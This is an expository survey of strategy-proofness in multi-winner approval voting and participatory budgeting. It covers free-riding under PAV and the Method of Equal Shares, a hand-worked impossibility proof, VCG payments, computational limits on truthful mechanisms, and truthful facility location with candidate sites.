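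The argument fails if she values her approved projects unequally. Suppose she values a library at 10 and a bench at 1, and the two compete for the last place. The other voters have given each of them five votes, and ties go to the bench. If she approves both, they tie at six and the bench wins. If she approves only the library, it wins by six votes to five. One of the two projects wins in either case, but she gains 9 when it is the library instead of the bench.

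Truthful voting also may not be a voter's best strategy when costs differ, even if she only cares how many projects she likes are funded. Suppose the town follows the usual rule of funding projects in order of votes. A pool costs the whole budget, and a bench and a path cost half each. Without her vote, the pool has five votes and the others have four each. She likes all three. If she votes for all of them, the pool wins with six votes and uses the whole budget. If she leaves out the pool, all three have five votes, and if the town breaks ties alphabetically, it funds the bench and the path. She then gets two projects she likes instead of one.

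Manipulation by groups of voters is harder to prevent than manipulation by individuals. Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues (2024), in *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting*, consider groups whose members misreport together so that at least one gains and none loses. Under the top-k rule, for example, a voter who is indifferent between two tied projects can vote for the one her friend wants. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every rule that selects k of at least k + 2 projects is open to such manipulation if it always selects the k projects that all voters approve when they approve the same k.

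The proof turns an election with rankings into one with approvals. It replaces each voter with several copies, where the first approves her top project, the second her top two, and so on. All the copies also approve k − 1 extra projects, so these win and leave one place for a real project. If the original voter could get a better project by lying, her copies could do the same as a group. None would be worse off, because any copy that approved the old winner also approves the new one, which is higher in her ranking. An approval rule that no group could manipulate would therefore give a strategy-proof rule for rankings, which leads to a contradiction by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

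### Free-riding under proportional rules

The top-k rule can leave large minorities without any project they approve, but the rules that protect these minorities give voters a simple way to manipulate. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), for example, gives a voter less weight as more of the projects she approves are selected. She may therefore benefit from not approving a project she likes if it will win without her vote, which is known as free-riding.

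In an example from Peters, five voters elect a committee of three. Three voters approve a, b and c, and the other two approve a, b and d. The table shows the PAV scores of the two leading committees when all ballots are honest and when the last voter claims to approve only d.

| Committee | Honest ballots | Last voter approves only d |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| a, b, d | 8.17 | 7.33 |

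By hiding her support for a and b, the last voter gets all three of her projects instead of two. The same lie works under the Method of Equal Shares with Add1, which raises every voter's starting amount until the chosen projects use enough of the budget. Suppose each project costs $600. If everyone is honest, the supporters of c can pay for it once each voter starts with $440, while d needs $540. If the last voter lies, the others pay for a and b, and she keeps all her money for d. The town can then buy d once each voter starts with $450, while c needs $500.

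Peters proved in 2018 that no rule can avoid this problem. The theorem uses very weak versions of both requirements:

- **Proportionality:** If voters fall into groups with no projects in common, and at least n/k of them approve one project and nothing else, the rule selects that project.
- **Strategy-proofness:** A voter can't drop projects from her ballot and thereby keep all the approved projects she would have had and gain another.

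No rule satisfies both when there are at least three places, more projects than places, and a number of voters divisible by the number of places. A 2020 revision closed a gap in the original proof by adding the condition that the rule never selects a project without supporters if it can fill the places with supported ones.

### Seven steps to a contradiction

Peters found the proof with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, but it can be followed by hand. With three voters, three places and four projects, one vote is enough to claim a place. If one voter approves only one project and nobody else approves it, that project must win, even when the other ballots overlap. When the other two voters each approve all three remaining projects, proportionality guarantees the first voter's project a place. If those two then shorten their ballots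 one at a time, neither change can make the first voter's project lose, because whoever made the change would gain by voting untruthfully, getting all three of the projects they want instead of two.

With the ballots in the first row below, projects c and d must win. Since a and b are interchangeable, we may assume that a takes the third place.

| Row | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
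| 1 | a, b | c | d | a, c, d |
| 2 | b | a, c | d | b, c, d |
| 3 | b | a | c, d | a, b, d |
| 4 | b | a, d | c | a, b, c |
| 5 | b | d | a, c | b, c, d |
| 6 | b | c, d | a | a, b, d |
| 7 | b | c | a, d | a, b, c |

Each row follows from the previous one in two moves. To get from row 1 to row 2, first let voter 2 approve a as well as c. The rule must still select a, c and d, since otherwise she could drop a and get both her projects, as in row 1. Then let voter 1 drop a. Now b and d must win, and the third project is a or c. If it were a, voter 1 would have gained b by dropping a, so it is c.

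After row 7, let voter 1 approve a again. The rule must still select a, b and c, because otherwise she could get both her projects by dropping a. But voter 3, who approves a and d, now gets only a. If she drops a, the ballots are the same as in row 1, where a and d both win. She gains by lying, so no rule can meet both requirements.

Peters extends the result to larger elections by copying voters and by adding projects and voters. The result doesn't cover two places, where the top-k rule meets both requirements if the number of voters is odd. We don't know whether the result holds for every large number of voters, except under the smaller Droop quota, for which Peters proves it when there are at least k² voters. A computer search suggests that there may be an exception when projects lie along a line and each voter approves a continuous stretch of it.

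### Trading representation for honesty

One response to the impossibility is to protect only some voters. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) considers elections in which parties, rather than individual candidates, win seats, and one party can win several. The impossibility still holds in this setting, but under the Chamberlin–Courant rule for approval ballots, voters with no approved party in the result can't gain by lying. It is the only Thiele rule with this property that also gives a weak guarantee of representation. Voters who are already represented can still free-ride. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) reports experiments in which rules closer to the top-k rule were less manipulable, and those that favour small groups most strongly were the most manipulable.

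Free-riding is also risky, because the voter may lose the project she left out. Sinay and Gonen (2026), in *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, ask how many other ballots she must know to be sure that dropping a project cannot hurt her and might help. Under PAV, n/k ballots can be enough. If that many voters approve only project p, it will win without her, and she can use her whole vote for another. If she knows at most n/(k + 1) − 1 ballots, rounded down, dropping a project is never safe in this sense.

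Sinay and Gonen then replace PAV's weights with d/(j + d − 1) for a voter's jth project. When d is 1 the rule is PAV, and as d grows the rule approaches the top-k rule. The table applies their formulas to 10,000 voters and ten places. The third column shows how many voters who approve the same project are enough to guarantee that at least one of them gets a project they approve.

| d | First three weights | Group with a guarantee | Known ballots up to which no drop is safe |
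|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 1,000 | 908 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 2,000 | 1,537 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 3/5 | 3,000 | 1,999 |
| 5 | 1, 5/6, 5/7 | 5,000 | 2,630 |

The trade-off is unfavorable because, at d = 3, a minority must be three times as large to have a guarantee, while a free rider needs only about twice as much information. The protection also applies only to voters who drop projects and refuse to take any risk. A voter who has seen a good opinion poll may be willing to take a small risk.

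*How Many Votes is a Lie Worth* (2026) proposes another measure, which compares the gain from a lie with what a voter could achieve by casting extra copies of her honest ballot. How PAV and the Method of Equal Shares perform on this measure is an open question. Voters can also free-ride when a group makes decisions one after another, by hiding their support for popular options so that they appear neglected. *Online Temporal Voting* (2026) presents results supporting the conjecture that proportionality and strategy-proofness conflict in this setting too.

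### Charging voters for their influence

If the organisers can charge money, honest voting and maximum total welfare are compatible. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, all voters report how much money each set is worth to them, and the organisers select the set with the highest total reported value. Each voter then pays the amount by which her participation reduces the value that everyone else receives.

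Suppose three people can have two of three projects, which they value in dollars as follows.

| | Park | Pond | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Cem | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The mechanism selects the park and the pond. Without Ann, it would have selected the pond and the path, which are worth $15 to Ben and Cem. The park and the pond are worth only $8 to them, so Ann pays the $7 difference. Ben and Cem pay nothing, because the result would be just as good for the others if either were absent. Ann's gain is $11 − $7 = $4. If she had hidden her interest in the park, she would have had only the pond, worth $2 to her.

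In general, a person's gain after payment is the total welfare of the selected set minus the most that the others could have had without her. She can't influence the second amount, so she does best by reporting honestly, which lets the mechanism maximize true total welfare. With additive values and equal costs, the mechanism only has to add up the values for each project and pick the k highest totals, as Buchfuhrer (2011) observes in *Limits on Computationally Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Public Projects*. If costs differ, it must solve the knapsack problem exactly.

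However, payments are hard to reconcile with public voting. Residents would have to pay for changing the result, and a rich resident can offer the same amount more easily than a poor one.

### When the best set is hard to find

VCG payments guarantee honesty only if the mechanism finds the best set of projects, and finding it is NP-hard when each person uses only her favourite of the projects built. Combining the payments with the greedy algorithm doesn't guarantee honesty. Suppose a town can build two parks. Ann values a northern park at 4 and a central one at 3, Ben values a southern park at 4 and the central one at 3, and each will use only one. The greedy algorithm builds the central park first, with a total value of 6, and then, say, the northern one. Ben gets 3. If he claims not to value the central park, the algorithm builds the northern and southern parks, and he gets 4. He pays nothing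 in either case, because Ann always gets her favourite.

One way to keep people honest is to fix a short list of possible sets in advance and find the best set on that list exactly. To choose 20 of Warsaw's 138 projects, the city could divide them into seven groups of 20, filling the last group with two projects from the others. If values are submodular, the groups' values add up to at least the value of all 138 projects, so the best group achieves at least a seventh of the maximum. The greedy algorithm guarantees 63%, but only if people are honest. When the number of projects to choose, k, is small, it is better to list one set for each project, filled up to k with arbitrary others. The best of these sets achieves at least 1/k of the maximum. By choosing whichever list suits k, the city can guarantee roughly 1/√m of the maximum, where m is the total number of projects.

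*On the hardness of being truthful* (Papadimitriou, Schapira and Singer, 2008) introduced this as the combinatorial public project problem and proved that fast truthful algorithms can do no better. Buchfuhrer describes the argument in two parts. First, every truthful algorithm for general submodular values must maximize a version of total welfare over a fixed list of sets. Second, a list that guarantees much more than 1/√m must be so long that it contains every selection from some fairly large group of projects. Finding the best set on such a list would solve an NP-hard problem. The conclusion assumes that circuits of moderate size cannot solve all problems in NP, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

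Buchfuhrer proves that a similar limit applies to VCG-based mechanisms even if each person values only two projects, at 1 each, and uses only one. But the top-k rule is truthful here without payments. The k projects it selects satisfy at least half as many people as any other k could, because they have at least as many votes and each person casts at most two of those votes.

The hardness results also depend on a strict definition of truthfulness, which rules out every profitable lie, including those nobody could find in practice. For some submodular values, Buchfuhrer proves the √m limit with only one person, whose interests are the same as the planner's. The model limits the algorithm's computing power but not people's, which Buchfuhrer regards as a weakness.

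Randomness helps if an honest report only has to be best on average. Under this condition, *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (Dughmi, 2011) matches the greedy algorithm's 63% for a broad class of submodular values when the planner may select at most k projects. If the planner must select exactly k, *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) proves, under the same assumption about circuits, that no fixed percentage is possible. The difference between at most k and exactly k doesn't matter if honest reports are assumed, since extra projects never reduce anyone's value, but a truthful mechanism can benefit from leaving places empty.

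### Truthful choice among candidate sites

Cities can't usually charge residents according to where they say they live, so research on truthful facility location mostly avoids payments. When a council is placing one clinic on a straight road, households have no reason to lie if it asks each for its nearest possible site and chooses the median report. A household west of the chosen site can change the result only by claiming to live east of it, which would move the clinic further away. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because distances along a road don't allow every ranking of the sites.

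The problem becomes much harder if the council must also choose what to build. *Truthful Facility Location with Candidate Locations and Limited Resources* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2025) considers a city that can afford to build one hospital, chosen from k types, at one of several sites on a line of length 1. A resident's utility is 1 minus their distance from the hospital if they approve of its type, and 0 if they don't.

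No deterministic strategy-proof rule guarantees any fixed share of the maximum welfare. Suppose the only site is at one end of the line, and two residents who approve different types both live very near the other end. At least one of them won't get the type she approves. If she lived next to the site instead, building her type would be worth 1, and building the other almost nothing. But the rule still couldn't build her type, because she could then get it from her real home by lying about her address.

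A randomized rule can guarantee 1/k of the maximum, and Kanellopoulos and Voudouris prove that no randomized rule can guarantee more. If the city knows where residents live and they can lie only about which types they approve, a deterministic rule can guarantee 1/2.325, or 43%, of the maximum. In this setting, no deterministic rule can guarantee more than two-thirds, and no randomized rule can guarantee more than five-sixths.

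*Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) studies a city that builds two different facilities at two different sites. The city knows which facilities each resident wants but not where she lives. A resident's cost is her total distance to the facilities she wants. The table shows the worst-case ratio of a strategy-proof rule's cost to the lowest possible cost, for n residents.

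| Sites and residents | Cost to minimize | Best rule without chance | Best rule with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a line | Total | 7 | Between 2.5 and 3 |
| On a line | Highest for any resident | 3 | 3 |
| Anywhere | Total | 2n − 1 | 4 for large n |
| Anywhere | Highest for any resident | 5 | Between 3.75 and 3.8 |

The bound of 2n − 1 grows with the population because distances that are not restricted to a line can produce any ranking of the sites, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. The city can do much better by drawing at random from simple rules, each of which follows the reports of residents chosen in advance.
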